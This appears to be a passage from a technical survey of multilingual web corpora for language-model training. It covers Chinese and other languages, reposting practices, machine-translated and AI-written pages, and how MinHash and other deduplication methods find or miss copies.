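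Two of the five collections lack reliable web addresses, so the figures for websites cover 141 million documents. Of these, about 2.3 million (less than 2%) come from government sites, 140,000 from Baidu and 57,000 from Chinese Wikipedia. CulturaX contains very little of Baidu's huge encyclopedia. It predates Baidu's decision to block Google and Bing in August 2024, so the block cannot be the reason. The low figure for Wikipedia matters less, since model builders can download the whole encyclopedia and add it separately.

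In *ChineseWebText 2.0*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) used software to label 3.8 terabytes of Chinese text by subject, allowing more than one label per document. It labelled 33% of documents as encyclopaedic, 28% as news and 0.55% as mathematics. The encyclopaedic share seems high given how little of CulturaX comes from Wikipedia and Baidu, but the two corpora differ, and the software learned its labels from texts sorted by keyword. The labels also don't depend on a page's origin, so a copied encyclopaedia entry would get the same label as the original.

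The same project shows how much unusable text remains in Chinese corpora after a first cleaning. The team started with 6.6 terabytes from corpora others had published. It discarded every source in which more than 30% of a sample was irrelevant, which removed about a third of the text. It then deleted very short texts, texts with too few Chinese characters, texts with many terms from a list of sensitive words, and duplicates. In the end, 58% was left.

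Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, is much scarcer. For *FineWeb-zhtw*, Lin, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) processed a Common Crawl release from mid-2024 and kept about 0.5% of it, or 14 gigabytes of text. Most of the discarded pages were in other languages. After language selection, the team had about 40 times as much English as Traditional Chinese. If English makes up around 40% of Common Crawl, Traditional Chinese makes up around 1%, and quality filters and deduplication removed perhaps half of that. This estimate is rough, partly because the team counted documents at first and measured the amount of text later.

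The remaining text was better than before but still mediocre. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the educational value of 1,000 documents from each of several stages on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rose from 1.54 after basic filtering to 2.04 after the last stage. Using a common rule for how much text a model of a given size needs, the team estimates that all of Common Crawl's releases combined would not contain enough Traditional Chinese to train a model with 70 billion parameters.

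### What speakers of other languages find

*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, larger version of the corpus that Burchell and colleagues built. Native or fluent speakers of 23 languages read random samples and marked documents that had defects. Pornography was below 2% in most languages. In Chinese, the plausible range was 0% to 3%, which is compatible with the count for mC4.

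Other defects were far more common. The speakers marked a text as unnatural if it was, for instance, a list of search terms or an obvious machine translation. They marked 2% to 8% of the Chinese texts as unnatural, 8% to 15% of the Persian and 13% to 23% of the Japanese. Leftover menus, cut-off sentences and similar flaws affected 0% to 5% of the Chinese texts, 35% to 45% of the Persian and 47% to 61% of the Japanese. These numbers are a weak basis for ranking languages because the speakers applied the categories differently. One Czech speaker marked 34% of texts as unnatural, and another marked 1%.

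Bible and Wikipedia sites dominate most of FineWeb2's languages, but mainly those with small collections. Only 203 of the corpus's language-script combinations have at least 10,000 documents. Penedo and colleagues attribute this dominance to the scarcity of online text in many languages and to language-identification software, which often had only the Bible as clean training material. Such software may recognise a translated psalm more easily than a football report in the same language, which would make the imbalance worse. Oepen and colleagues used different software and still found up to 25 languages with more than half their documents from biblical sites.

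Some of the text is in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues report that when a small language has a large relative, text in the larger one can make up more than 90% of what the software collects for the smaller one. About a third of the roughly 1,900 languages they checked had problems of this kind in over 10% of documents. The researchers removed many of the misidentified documents using lists of distinctive words.

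### Machine-translated pages

Many websites use software to translate their pages into dozens of languages. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) examined 6.38 billion sentences from the web that had a translation in at least one other language. Of these, 57.1% existed in three or more languages, a share that does not apply to the web as a whole because the study left out untranslated sentences. Sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten with the least. Human translators rarely produce so many versions of one sentence, so a high number suggests machine translation. Sentences with many versions were also shorter. Chinese sentences averaged 28 characters when they existed in two languages and 19 when they existed in eight or more.

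*MameLoshnLM* (2026), which describes a Yiddish language model, reports that only 42.2% of the documents labeled Yiddish in the mC4 corpus are genuine. Another 21.9% are Hebrew, which uses the same alphabet, and at least 29.8% are machine translations. The researchers identified the translations from web addresses that showed that a page was one of many automatic versions of the same site, so they would have missed translated pages with ordinary addresses.

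Recognising a machine translation from the text alone is much harder. Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, gave sentences to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 without examples and asked whether a person or a machine had translated them. The models caught 14% to 30% of the machine translations into English and 14% to 46% of those into Swahili. They did better in Spanish, at 56% to 60%. Smaller programs trained for the task did well on translation systems they had seen in training, but missed many more translations from unfamiliar systems. Bad translations were the easiest to catch, so a count based on such tools would miss many of the best ones, and the error would vary by language.

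### AI-written pages

The audits of mC4 and CulturaX describe a web from before ChatGPT or shortly after its release. Newer crawls contain a lot of text written by language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl releases between 2019 and August 2026. It estimates that AI wrote or edited text on about 24% of pages in the latest release. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. In February 2023, the two shares differed by less than one percentage point.

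The figure for languages other than English depends heavily on a correction. Detection software misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human text, so Visokay and colleagues measured both kinds of error and adjusted for them. In a test set of several languages other than English, their detector caught only 36% of the AI-written texts. If it flags 6 pages in 100 and false alarms are ignored, the corrected estimate is 6 ÷ 0.36, or about 17 pages in 100. If it caught 20% of the AI text in some language, the same 6 pages would imply 30. The test set included Chinese but not Japanese, French or Spanish, and its AI texts came from models of about 2023. The researchers therefore give no estimate for any single language other than English.

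Most other measurements cover English alone. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used the same detector on 490,000 English pages, without a comparable correction, and found signs of AI authorship on more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *Beyond speculation* (2025) compares languages, but only in social-media posts that fact-checkers had examined. The highest shares of AI text were 4.7% in Polish and 4.2% in French. Posts that attract fact-checkers are unusual, so these shares are weak evidence about ordinary web pages.

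In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) crawled websites in seven South Slavic languages, including Serbian, Bulgarian and Slovene, two years after an earlier crawl. They inspected the sites that supplied the most text and found that machine-generated sites now contributed a significant portion. Only about a fifth of the texts overlapped with the earlier crawl, so a corpus in these languages can change a great deal within two years.

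## How reposting works and how much of it there is

A crawler that cannot read an app can still collect an article published there if someone copies it to an open website. The copy may keep the full text and the author's name, or neither. Corpus builders find large numbers of duplicates, but only some are reposts.

### Kinds of repost

The usual Chinese word for reprinting is *zhuanzai*. A licensed reprint normally contains the whole article and names the author and the original outlet. In April 2015 China's National Copyright Administration said that online media reprinting other people's work must get permission, pay for it, name the author and source, and leave the substance unchanged. On WeChat, authors can list the accounts that may reprint an article.

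Many copiers ignore these rules. In ordinary plagiarism (*chaoxi*), the copier keeps most of the wording but deletes the byline, and often the links and notes. Suppose Lin Yue's article about Heron Bridge ends with a note giving the archive file number. A site that deletes the note still publishes the correct date, 1931, but its readers can't check it.

People also carry posts from one platform to another, which Chinese speakers call *banyun* ("hauling"). Someone copies the text from a closed app and pastes it into an open forum or blog, often without the pictures. If Lin later puts the article on her own website, the copy will have the earlier date on the open web and look like the original.

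In a rewritten repost (*xigao*, "washing a manuscript"), the writer keeps the facts and the order of the argument but changes the words. "The county opened Heron Bridge in 1931" might become "Traffic first crossed Heron Bridge in 1931", which is a slightly different claim and may be false. Software that does this, sold as "fake original" (*wei yuanchuang*) tools, existed long before chatbots, which reword text better. Deduplication usually misses a thorough rewrite, so one person's research can look like the work of several.

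Official copy (*tonggao*) is a single text that a news agency or government office writes for many outlets to print, often word for word. The outlets have permission and usually name the agency. State-scripted news is the extreme case, but companies spread press releases in much the same way.

### Why copying pays

Chinese content platforms such as Toutiao and Baijiahao pay account holders a share of advertising revenue, which depends largely on how many people read their articles. A copied article takes minutes to produce and can earn as much as one that took weeks. Xiao Fang, the reporter quoted by Language Log, also complained that Chinese platforms judge content by whether it "kills time and drives revenue". This is one journalist's opinion, without figures on copying, but it is consistent with how the platforms pay.

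Search engines give sites another reason to copy. They usually group nearly identical pages and show one of them, ideally the original. If the original is inside a closed app, the search engine can show only a copy, and the site with the highest-ranking copy gets the visitors. A site can therefore gain more by copying an article from WeChat than by copying one from an open website, where the original would compete for the same searches.

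Platforms try to protect authors with originality checks. Since 2015 WeChat has let writers mark their articles as original. Its software compares new articles with the marked ones and can stop an unauthorised copy from being published as an original. This encourages copiers to post the article on another site, which the check does not cover, or to reword it until the software no longer recognises it. In December 2018 WeChat began referring complaints about rewritten articles to a panel of established writers, evidently because it found rewording hard to judge automatically. A rewrite that passes a platform's check will probably also survive deduplication in a corpus, since both rely on finding shared text.

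In China, government rules also cause a lot of legal copying. Commercial news portals are generally not allowed to report political news themselves. Since June 2017, online services that reprint news have had to take it from approved outlets and give the source, original author and original title. The 2021 list of approved outlets has 1,358 entries. Many websites carry the same articles because they have few legal alternatives. Since the rules require attribution, these copies in principle have better provenance than most.

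It is hard to say how common each kind of repost is, because corpus builders count duplicates without sorting them by kind and miss most rewritten reposts.

### Three causes of duplicates

Most figures on duplicates come from teams that were cleaning a corpus, not studying copying. Their software does not distinguish between reposted pages, pages that a crawler fetched twice, and pages built from the same template.

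Repeated crawls account for a large share of duplicate pages. Common Crawl issues several releases a year, and each revisits many of the same addresses. According to *Krutrim LLM* (2024), which describes a model for Indian languages, a typical release has about 3 billion pages, 2 billion of them already in earlier releases. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, combined 21 releases from 2020 to 2023. Deduplication reduced their collection from 646 million pages to 186 million, a loss of 71%. When two pages matched, the team kept the one crawled more recently, and fewer than a fifth of the pages from around 2020 remained. This suggests that reposting did not cause most of the loss, since there would then be no obvious reason for old pages to be removed so much more often than new ones.

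The effect also shows in Wikipedia's share of a corpus. In the older version of Oepen and colleagues' corpus, more than 20 languages had at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia. The number of such languages fell to seven after the team removed near-duplicates across all crawls instead of within each one. Most of those articles were duplicated because different crawls had collected them repeatedly, not because anyone had reposted them.

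*CCNet* (2019), which describes software for cleaning Common Crawl, reports that duplicated paragraphs make up 70% of the text in a release. That figure includes copied articles, but also the text that surrounds articles and appears on thousands of pages, such as menus, cookie warnings and contact details. Text can also be repeated within a page. Du, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinese Tiny LLM*, noticed that much of their crawled text contained the same lines two or three times on one page. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes a Chinese and English model, reports the same problem in its Chinese pages.

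Templates can make whole pages look like copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes flight advertisements that were identical except for the cities, countries and dates. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times in C4, an English web corpus. Wikipedia also has templated pages in some languages, because bots wrote many short articles from databases. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) reports that near-duplicate detection removed 80% of the articles in Cebuano (a language of the Philippines), 58% in Vietnamese and 47% in Swedish. These rates are among the highest on record, even though the articles all came from Wikipedia and were not copied from another website.

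Real reposts show up most clearly in news. Lee and colleagues ran the same software on C4 and on RealNews, a corpus of English news articles. It classed 3.04% of the documents in C4 and 13.63% of those in RealNews as near-duplicates. Many of the RealNews matches were the same article on several news sites. The builders of both corpora had already removed some copies by simpler methods, so the figures describe only what was left. Still, they show that news is heavily reposted in English too.

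### Why removal rates differ so much

The share of text that deduplication removes is hard to interpret because it depends on how the corpus was built. Even for English, it ranges from 3% in C4 to 80% in the English web corpus used in *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a French and English model. C4 comes from one month of Common Crawl and had already been partly deduplicated, while the other corpus combines 99 Common Crawl releases. The 75% reduction for Olmo 3 is likewise a poor guide to how much English speakers copy.

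*Gaperon* also shows how much the result depends on which documents the software compares. Its French web text started at 3.5 trillion tokens. The team first divided the text into parts and deduplicated each one separately, which removed 43% of the text and left 2 trillion tokens. It then merged the parts and deduplicated the combined text, which left 822 billion tokens, 77% fewer than at the start.

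Teams often restrict these comparisons because comparing every document with every other takes too much computing power or removes too much text. The *Krutrim LLM* team split its documents into batches of 10 million, so two copies in different batches both survived. Oepen and colleagues compared documents across all crawls for most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, which have the most text. Readers therefore can't tell from their corpus whether Chinese has more duplicates than Korean or Persian.

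Duplication rates also depend on the size of the collection. A small collection is less likely to contain the other copies of an article, and Penedo and colleagues note that smaller datasets have smaller duplicate clusters. Some teams measure duplication in documents and others in tokens or paragraphs, and they set different thresholds for how similar two texts must be to count as duplicates. A fair comparison between languages needs the same method, similar sources and collections of similar size.

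| Text | Scope | Removed as duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| English web, C4 (Lee and colleagues) | One month, partly deduplicated before | 3.0% of documents |
| English news, RealNews (Lee and colleagues) | News sites, partly deduplicated before | 13.6% of documents |
| Japanese web (Okazaki and colleagues) | 21 Common Crawl releases | 71% of pages |
| French web (*Gaperon*) | Large multi-release corpus | 77% of tokens |
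| English web (*Gaperon*) | 99 Common Crawl releases | 80% of the corpus |
| Cebuano Wikipedia (*How Good is Your Wikipedia?*) | One website | 80% of articles |

### Armenian and Russian news with one recipe

*From Zero to Hero* (Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2026), a study of Armenian news, avoids several of these problems. Its corpus comes from public Armenian news sites that one of the researchers had been crawling since 2011. The crawler stored each article's title, text, address and outlet in a database instead of saving the whole web page, so the corpus contains almost no boilerplate. Because it comes from a single long-running crawl, it also lacks the overlap between releases that inflates the figures for Common Crawl.

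The team published a count for each stage of the work:

| Stage | Articles left | Articles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Language identification | 5,817,343 | |
| Removal of exact copies | 5,436,984 | 380,359 |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 4,515,497 | 921,487 |

Deduplication removed 1,301,846 of the 5,817,343 articles, or 22.4%. The first stage removed 6.5% of the articles, and the second removed 16.9% of those that remained. As a check, the team ran a different deduplication program on the same articles, and it flagged 23.5%.

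Arakelyan and colleagues then applied their deduplication method to a Russian collection from the same crawler, and it removed only 0.9%. They conclude that the high Armenian rate comes from Armenian news, not from their software. The comparison does at least show that the method doesn't find many duplicates in every collection.

The finding is weaker evidence that Russian news sites copy less than Armenian ones, because the team does not report how large the Russian collection is or which outlets it covers. A collection drawn mainly from one outlet would contain few reposts even if Russian sites often copied from one another.

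A smaller test by the same team shows how much a collection's size can affect its measured duplicate rate. In a random 1% sample of the Armenian articles, the recipe found only 449 duplicates among 57,801 articles, or 0.8%, which is close to the Russian figure. The rate is low because if an article has exactly one copy, the chance that both land in a 1% sample is one in 10,000. If all Armenian duplicates came in pairs, the measured rate would fall from 22.4% to about 0.2%, so the 0.8% suggests that many articles appeared more than twice. A small Russian collection would not necessarily behave like this random sample, because a crawler that collects every article from a few sites keeps all the copies those sites made of each other. But without the Russian collection's size and list of outlets, nobody can tell how much of the gap between 22.4% and 0.9% comes from journalists' habits.

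The Armenian rate may also include articles that were not reposted. The software replaces every digit with a zero before it compares articles, so daily exchange-rate reports that differ only in their numbers could count as copies. The team chose a looser similarity threshold than usual because news sites often shorten or edit what they reprint. The team argues that a standard threshold would have missed most of the real reprints. The looser threshold makes 22.4% a better estimate of copying among Armenian news sites, but a poor figure to compare with rates from other corpora.

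### Persian and China's minority languages

The evidence on Persian is mostly descriptive. In *Matina*, Hosseinbeigi, Taherinezhad and colleagues (2025) collected Persian text from websites, books, academic papers and social media. In the pages they crawled themselves, deduplication removed more documents than all the earlier cleaning. They say this is because their crawler followed nested links to the same content and because many Persian news sites repost what other agencies have published. They do not say how much each contributed.

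The team collected social media documents from Twitter, Telegram and Eitaa, an Iranian messaging app, and only 1.6% of them were left after all processing. The rest were not all reposts, because cleaning had already removed many very short messages, replies and posts with little content. The surviving documents held about 10% of the original tokens. Many Telegram messages were close copies, though. Channels often posted the same notice about gold, currency or goods with a new price or date, which can be useful to readers but adds almost nothing for a model learning Persian. To catch these copies, the team deleted all numbers before looking for duplicates and restored them afterwards.

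China's minority languages have a much smaller web. For *MC2*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) collected text in Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh in Arabic script and Mongolian in its traditional script. There were so few websites that the team could list the good ones for each language by hand. The collected text contained duplicates because the sites "often repost from each other" and because the new crawl overlapped with older corpora that the team had added.

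The team gives no separate figure for reposts, but deduplication and filtering together reduced its new Uyghur crawl from 1.1 gigabytes to about 0.5, and its Tibetan crawl from 2.0 to 1.7. Menus, headers and footers also add repeated text. Of 100 Tibetan pages the team sampled from the older corpus CulturaX, 42 still contained headers or footers. In a language with few sites, a menu can make up a noticeable part of the available text, and one much-copied article can be most of a model's training text on a subject.

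### Chinese compared with English

People often say that the Chinese web contains more copied text than the English web, and the duplicate count reported by Du and colleagues is weak evidence against this. They trained a model on about 1.25 trillion tokens, two-thirds of them Chinese, and report around 110 billion duplicate tokens, "mostly in English". They considered this text high-quality and deliberately used it twice. They had also removed exact copies, near-duplicates and repeated lines from their Chinese text, so few Chinese duplicates should remain.

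*CulturaX* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) allows a better comparison because it gives counts for each stage of building the corpus and uses one method and one similarity threshold for every large language. The table shows the effect of near-duplicate removal alone, with percentages calculated from those counts.

| Language | Documents before (millions) | Documents after (millions) | Removed |
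|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,586.9 | 3,308.3 | 7.8% |
| Russian | 922.3 | 845.6 | 8.3% |
| Persian | 70.3 | 62.4 | 11.2% |
| German | 515.8 | 447.1 | 13.3% |
| Chinese | 258.4 | 222.4 | 13.9% |
| Dutch | 148.2 | 125.5 | 15.3% |
| Korean | 25.2 | 21.2 | 16.0% |
| Japanese | 137.9 | 114.6 | 16.9% |

Chinese lost nearly twice as large a share of its documents as English, which gives the common claim some support. But its rate is close to that of German and lower than those of Dutch, Korean and Japanese. Closed platforms and pay-per-view accounts can hardly explain a difference from English that German shares. A language's rate can also differ between collections. Russian lost 8.3% of its documents here and 0.9% in the collection of Arakelyan and colleagues.

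The table does not separate reposts from repeated crawls of the same page. The five collections in CulturaX all come from Common Crawl, and one of them covers 71 monthly releases, so the same page can appear several times. This overlap may well differ between languages. A later step by Nguyen and colleagues offers a partial check. It removed documents that shared a web address with another document but whose text differed enough to escape the earlier step, as happens when a site updates a page between two crawls. This step removed 1.7% of the remaining Chinese documents, 2.0% of the English and 6.0% of the German, so repeated crawls of updated pages were no more common in Chinese than in English. Repeated crawls of unchanged pages are still counted with the reposts in the main table.

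The method compares runs of five words, and Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, so the same threshold could be stricter or looser in those languages than in English. The table also leaves out thorough rewrites in every language. If Chinese writers rewrite more than English ones to get past originality checks, the true difference could be larger than these counts show.

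## How copies are found and removed, and what is lost

Corpus builders usually look for identical documents first, because finding them takes little computing power. They then look for near-identical ones, and some also delete passages that recur inside otherwise different documents. These steps catch most plain copies but miss most rewritten ones. When a group of copies is found, the builders' rule for which one to keep determines which version the model learns from.

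### Exact copies

To find identical documents, the software computes a hash of each text, which is a number derived from all its characters. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do if the hash is long enough. The software can then find copies among billions of documents by looking for repeated hashes.

Ettinger and colleagues did this within each of 104 Common Crawl releases and then across all of them, which removed about two-thirds of the English documents that had passed their filters. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a corpus of German academic websites, reports that 786 million extracted texts contained only 111 million distinct ones. As in the Japanese corpus, repeated crawls probably produced more of these copies than reposting did.

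A hash does not show how similar two texts are. If one website adds "Source: internet" to Lin Yue's article about Heron Bridge and another does not, the two hashes will be completely different and both copies will stay. A single leftover menu item has the same effect.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

To find near-duplicates, most teams use MinHash, a method that the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997. It breaks each document into shingles, which are short overlapping runs of words, usually five words long. The sentence "The county opened Heron Bridge in 1931" has seven words and therefore three shingles, the last of which is "opened Heron Bridge in 1931". The Jaccard similarity of two documents, written s, is a ratio of two counts:

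s = (shingles found in both documents) ÷ (shingles found in at least one of them)

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is 1 when they have the same shingles (short, overlapping runs of words or characters) and 0 when they share none. Computing it for every pair in a large corpus is infeasible. After removing exact copies, Ettinger and colleagues still had 12.7 billion documents, which make about 80 billion billion pairs.

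MinHash avoids most of these comparisons. The software applies a hash function to every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest result. If it does the same for a second document, the two smallest numbers will be equal with probability s. This is because each shingle in the pooled set from both documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two documents agree only if the shingle with that number is in both.

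One such number says little, so the software repeats the process with many hash functions. Penedo and colleagues use FineWeb's settings, with 112 numbers per document arranged in 14 bands of eight. The software treats two documents as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. With b bands of r numbers each, the chance that a given band agrees is s^r, and the chance that no band agrees is (1 − s^r)^b. This gives the probability of detection:

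probability of detection = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For s = 0.8, any given band agrees with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17. The probability that none of the 14 bands agrees is 0.83^14, or about 0.08, so the software detects the pair about 92% of the time.

### Why rewritten reposts survive

The table applies the formula to FineWeb's settings. The last column shows how little editing it takes to reach each level of similarity, assuming a 1,000-word article with changes spaced evenly, so that each changed word alters five shingles.

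| Similarity s | Chance that one band agrees | Chance of detection | Changed words per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16.8% | 92% | 22 |
| 0.72 | 7.2% | 65% | 32 |
| 0.60 | 1.7% | 21% | 50 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 5% | 66 |
| 0.33 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 100 |

A copier who replaces one word in twenty with a synonym will escape detection about four times in five. One who replaces one word in ten will almost always escape, even if every fact and the order of the argument stay the same. Chatbots and "fake original" tools usually change much more than that.

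A copy with a changed fact, however, is easy to detect as a copy. If a website reprints Lin's article but changes 1931 to 1928 in one place, the two versions have a similarity of 0.99, and the software will almost certainly delete one of them. MinHash therefore treats a true and a false version of an article as duplicates, but keeps a faithful paraphrase as if it were new evidence.

After finding the matching pairs, the software joins them into duplicate clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C have little in common. To correct for this, Ettinger and colleagues compute the actual similarities within each cluster before deleting anything. This check removes false matches but cannot recover copies that MinHash missed. Their settings for web pages, 26 bands of 11, are also stricter than FineWeb's and find a pair with a similarity of 0.6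 only 9% of the time.

Near-identical copies can survive too if the software never compares them. Ettinger and colleagues divided their documents into 32 parts and looked for near-duplicates only within each part. If documents were assigned at random, two copies had a one in 32 chance of being in the same part, so five or six out of six slightly different reposts would usually survive. Penedo and colleagues compare documents across a whole language, which would leave only one. Even with the 32 parts, 10,000 near-identical copies would be reduced to at most 32, one per part. The step removed almost a quarter of the remaining documents, probably mostly from pages with very many copies.

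### Reprinted news

If a news site prints the first 60% of an agency report unchanged, the copy has a similarity of 0.6 to the original. Deduplication with FineWeb's settings would detect such a copy about a fifth of the time.

Arakelyan and colleagues cite Silcock and colleagues' *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* to support their looser threshold. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* used historical American newspapers, many of which had printed the same agency reports. People labelled the articles that came from the same report, and neural networks trained on such examples recognised reprints much better than methods that count shared runs of words. Scanning errors in old newspapers lower the similarity between copies, so modern web reprints should be somewhat easier to find.

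The Armenian team aimed for a similarity near 0.72 instead of the usual 0.8, but it used the same settings as FineWeb, 14 bands of eight hashes. Ettinger and colleagues, who use these settings for scientific papers, say they target 0.75. Both figures are reasonable because the chance of detection rises gradually with similarity. Heavily shortened reprints would still usually go undetected, so the Armenian duplicate rate of 22.4% probably leaves out many of them.

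Okazaki and colleagues used much stricter settings for their Japanese corpus, with 20 numbers in each band. They report a 92.5% chance of detecting a pair with a similarity of 0.9. That figure is correct for 20 bands, but their paper lists 40, which would raise the chance to 99.4%. At a similarity of 0.8, the chance would be only 21% with 20 bands and 37% with 40. Deduplication removed 71% of their pages but probably left many edited reprints in the corpus.

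### What changes in Chinese

Chinese is written without spaces between words, so software that splits text only at spaces and punctuation treats a whole clause as one word. A shingle of five such "words" can span a sentence or more, so changing a single character alters a large share of a short article's shingles. Penedo and colleagues avoid this by using a word segmenter, a program that estimates where words begin and end.

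A simpler option is to use runs of five characters, but these are shorter than runs of five words, which changes the results. Suppose a Chinese article has 1,000 words and 1,500 characters, and a copier replaces 50 evenly spaced words of two characters each. Runs of five words give a similarity of 0.60 and a 21% chance of detection, while runs of five characters give about 0.67 and 42%. Two teams could therefore report the same MinHash settings for Chinese and still remove different numbers of reposts.

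Copies in different scripts are even harder to match. For example, the character for "bridge" is 桥 in the simplified script of mainland websites and 橋 in traditional script. If only one character in ten differed, the similarity between an article and its exact conversion would be about 0.3, and FineWeb's settings would detect fewer than one such pair in a thousand. The real share of differing characters is higher. Penedo and colleagues keep Chinese in both scripts in one collection, but this helps only if the software converts one script to the other before comparing articles.

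A team can make such conversions without altering the text it publishes. Arakelyan and colleagues compare a simplified version of each article, with punctuation removed and variant forms of letters made uniform, but release the articles with their original wording. A Chinese team could likewise convert scripts in a temporary version.

### Repeated lines and passages

MinHash compares whole documents, so it misses a menu or quotation that recurs on thousands of otherwise different pages. Several teams find these repeated passages with a suffix array. As *DataComp-LM* (2024) explains, the software joins all the documents into one long string and sorts every position in it by the text that follows. This puts identical passages next to each other, wherever they occurred in the corpus. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a project that counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, because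 shorter ones produced too many false positives.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Index SLM Technical Report* how the Chinese video platform Bilibili used this method for a model trained mainly on Chinese and English. They argue that it finds repeated text that methods based on whole sentences or paragraphs would miss. For example, one drop-down menu listing the months occurred 156,000 times in Common Crawl.

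*MAP-Neo* did not use exact matching for its Chinese text. When a page repeated the same content, the text extraction software often dropped a word or two from one of the repetitions. Exact matching would then delete the identical parts and leave the unmatched words between them, making the page hard to read.

The team instead split each document into lines at punctuation marks and deleted any line similar to an earlier one. It measured similarity by edit distance, the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one line into the other. Lines of at least 15 characters counted as similar if the distance was less than a tenth of the shorter line's length. Shorter lines had to match exactly.

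This rule loses important information when a small difference matters. If a page has two 30-character sentences about Heron Bridge that differ only in the year, changing 1931 to 1928 takes two replacements. Two is less than a tenth of 30, so the software deletes the second sentence, and the page no longer shows that the accounts disagree.

Ettinger and colleagues deal with leftover fragments differently. They look for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes and delete them, along with any short piece of unique text between them. This step removed 14% of their text. In the main part of their report, they write that at least one occurrence of each repeated passage stays, but in the appendix they describe deleting every occurrence.

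Deleting repeated paragraphs could also remove credits. A line naming a news agency and an editor may appear on thousands of pages, so software that compares paragraphs across the corpus can't distinguish it from a cookie warning. *CCNet* compares paragraphs this way, so it may keep an article while deleting its source line. The *MAP-Neo* rule is safer because it compares lines only within one document.

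### Which copy survives

When a cluster contains several versions of a text, the builders need a rule for choosing which one to keep. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an open web corpus whose builders removed copies by working from the newest crawl back to the oldest, so they kept the newer copies. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model trained on web pages and on curated sources such as Wikipedia, scientific papers and court opinions. When a text appeared in both, its builders kept the curated copy.

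| Corpus | Copy that stays |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3, exact copies (Ettinger and colleagues) | An arbitrary one |
| Olmo 3, near-duplicates (Ettinger and colleagues) | The one with the latest crawl date |
| Japanese web corpus (Okazaki and colleagues) | The more recently crawled one |
| RedPajama's web corpus (*RedPajama*) | The one from the newest crawl |
| Armenian news, exact copies (Arakelyan and colleagues) | The longest one |
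| K2-V2 (*K2-V2*) | One from a curated source, if there is one |

None of these rules identifies the original. If an original and six reposts are all on the open web, an arbitrary choice will keep the original one time in seven. Curated sources are more likely to have a clear origin, but they seldom contain the blog posts and news articles that people repost most.

Keeping the latest copy probably favours reposts even more, though this is inferred from how the rule works and these teams did not measure it. While an original and its repost are both online, either may have the later crawl date, since the crawler visits them in no particular order. Once the original disappears or its site blocks crawlers, the crawler can only revisit the repost, which then has the later date. This could be common, because Chinese pages often disappear and reliable news sites block AI crawlers more often than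 unreliable ones do.

The longest copy may be a better choice because it is more likely to include the author's notes, though it may also include the most leftover menus. Arakelyan and colleagues apply this rule only to exact copies, so it rarely makes much difference. Their database also records publication dates and outlets, so they could choose the earliest copy instead.

*RefinedGAW* shows that builders can remove copies without discarding their history. For each distinct text, the corpus lists the addresses where the crawler found it, the dates and the number of visits. It also links the text to other versions from the same address. Researchers can use these records to find the earliest known copy or to study how a page changed. But the method joins only exact copies, so each slightly different repost has a separate record. And if an article first appeared in a closed app, the earliest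 copy on record will be a repost.

### Is a much-copied page a better page?

People may copy an article because it is good, so removing copies could also remove useful information about quality. Penedo and colleagues, who built FineWeb, found that removing copies across all Common Crawl releases could give worse results than removing them within each release. They explain that pages with no copies are often of low quality, and that removing the copies of other pages gives these pages a larger share of the corpus.

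*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) gives further evidence that removing copies does not always help. It compares models trained on a sample of an English corpus with models trained on a version with near-duplicates removed more thoroughly. After one pass through the data, the first group scored 58.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the second 56.8. The paper suggests that thorough deduplication becomes more useful when a model sees the same data many times. After ten passes, the models trained on the more thoroughly deduplicated data were slightly ahead on one set of tests (49.5 to 49.0) but still behind on MMLU (51.4 to 52.9).

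Builders disagree about what the number of copies indicates. Ettinger and colleagues call a higher count a weak sign of a better document, although they discard the count. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes another open model, more cautiously notes that reposts, repeated crawls and templates all add copies, and that only some of these causes indicate anything about quality.

The group behind that model built a web corpus called TxT360. An early version repeated documents more often if they had more copies. A document with two to five copies appeared three times in the training data, and one with more than 1,000 appeared ten times. Penedo and colleagues object that the most heavily copied pages are generally worse, and that the same cut-offs cannot suit both large and small languages. The later *K2-V2* recommends using the number of years a page stays online instead. That would favour stable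 websites, but it could penalise Chinese pages that disappeared for political reasons.

To estimate quality, Penedo and colleagues checked how often their later filters removed documents from clusters of each size. In French, the filters removed an above-average share of pages with no copies and of pages with very many copies, and the smallest share of pages with a moderate number. Most other languages they checked showed the same U-shaped pattern, though the best cluster size depended on the size of the collection. Training small models on clusters of different sizes gave similar results.

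Quality rises with the number of copies at first, as Ettinger and colleagues suggest, and then falls, which partly reconciles the two views. The filters check for problems such as repeated phrases, missing punctuation and unusual word lengths, so "quality" here means that a page reads like normal prose, even if what it says is false.

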